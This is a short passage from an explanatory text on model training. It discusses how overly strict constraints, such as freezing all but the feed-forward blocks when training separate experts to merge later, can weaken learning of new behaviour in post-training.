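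A constraint that is too strict can prevent the model from learning the new behavior well. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) trains experts on different subjects separately, then combines them in one model. Earlier methods did this in pre-training by freezing everything except the feed-forward blocks, but the same restriction made the experts significantly worse in post-training, the stage that includes supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that learning new behavior also requires changes to attention, while new knowledge fits mostly in the feed-forward blocks. The random subnetworks in the multilingual study by Choenni and colleagues are a more extreme example of a badly chosen constraint, since they were highly specialized but inaccurate.
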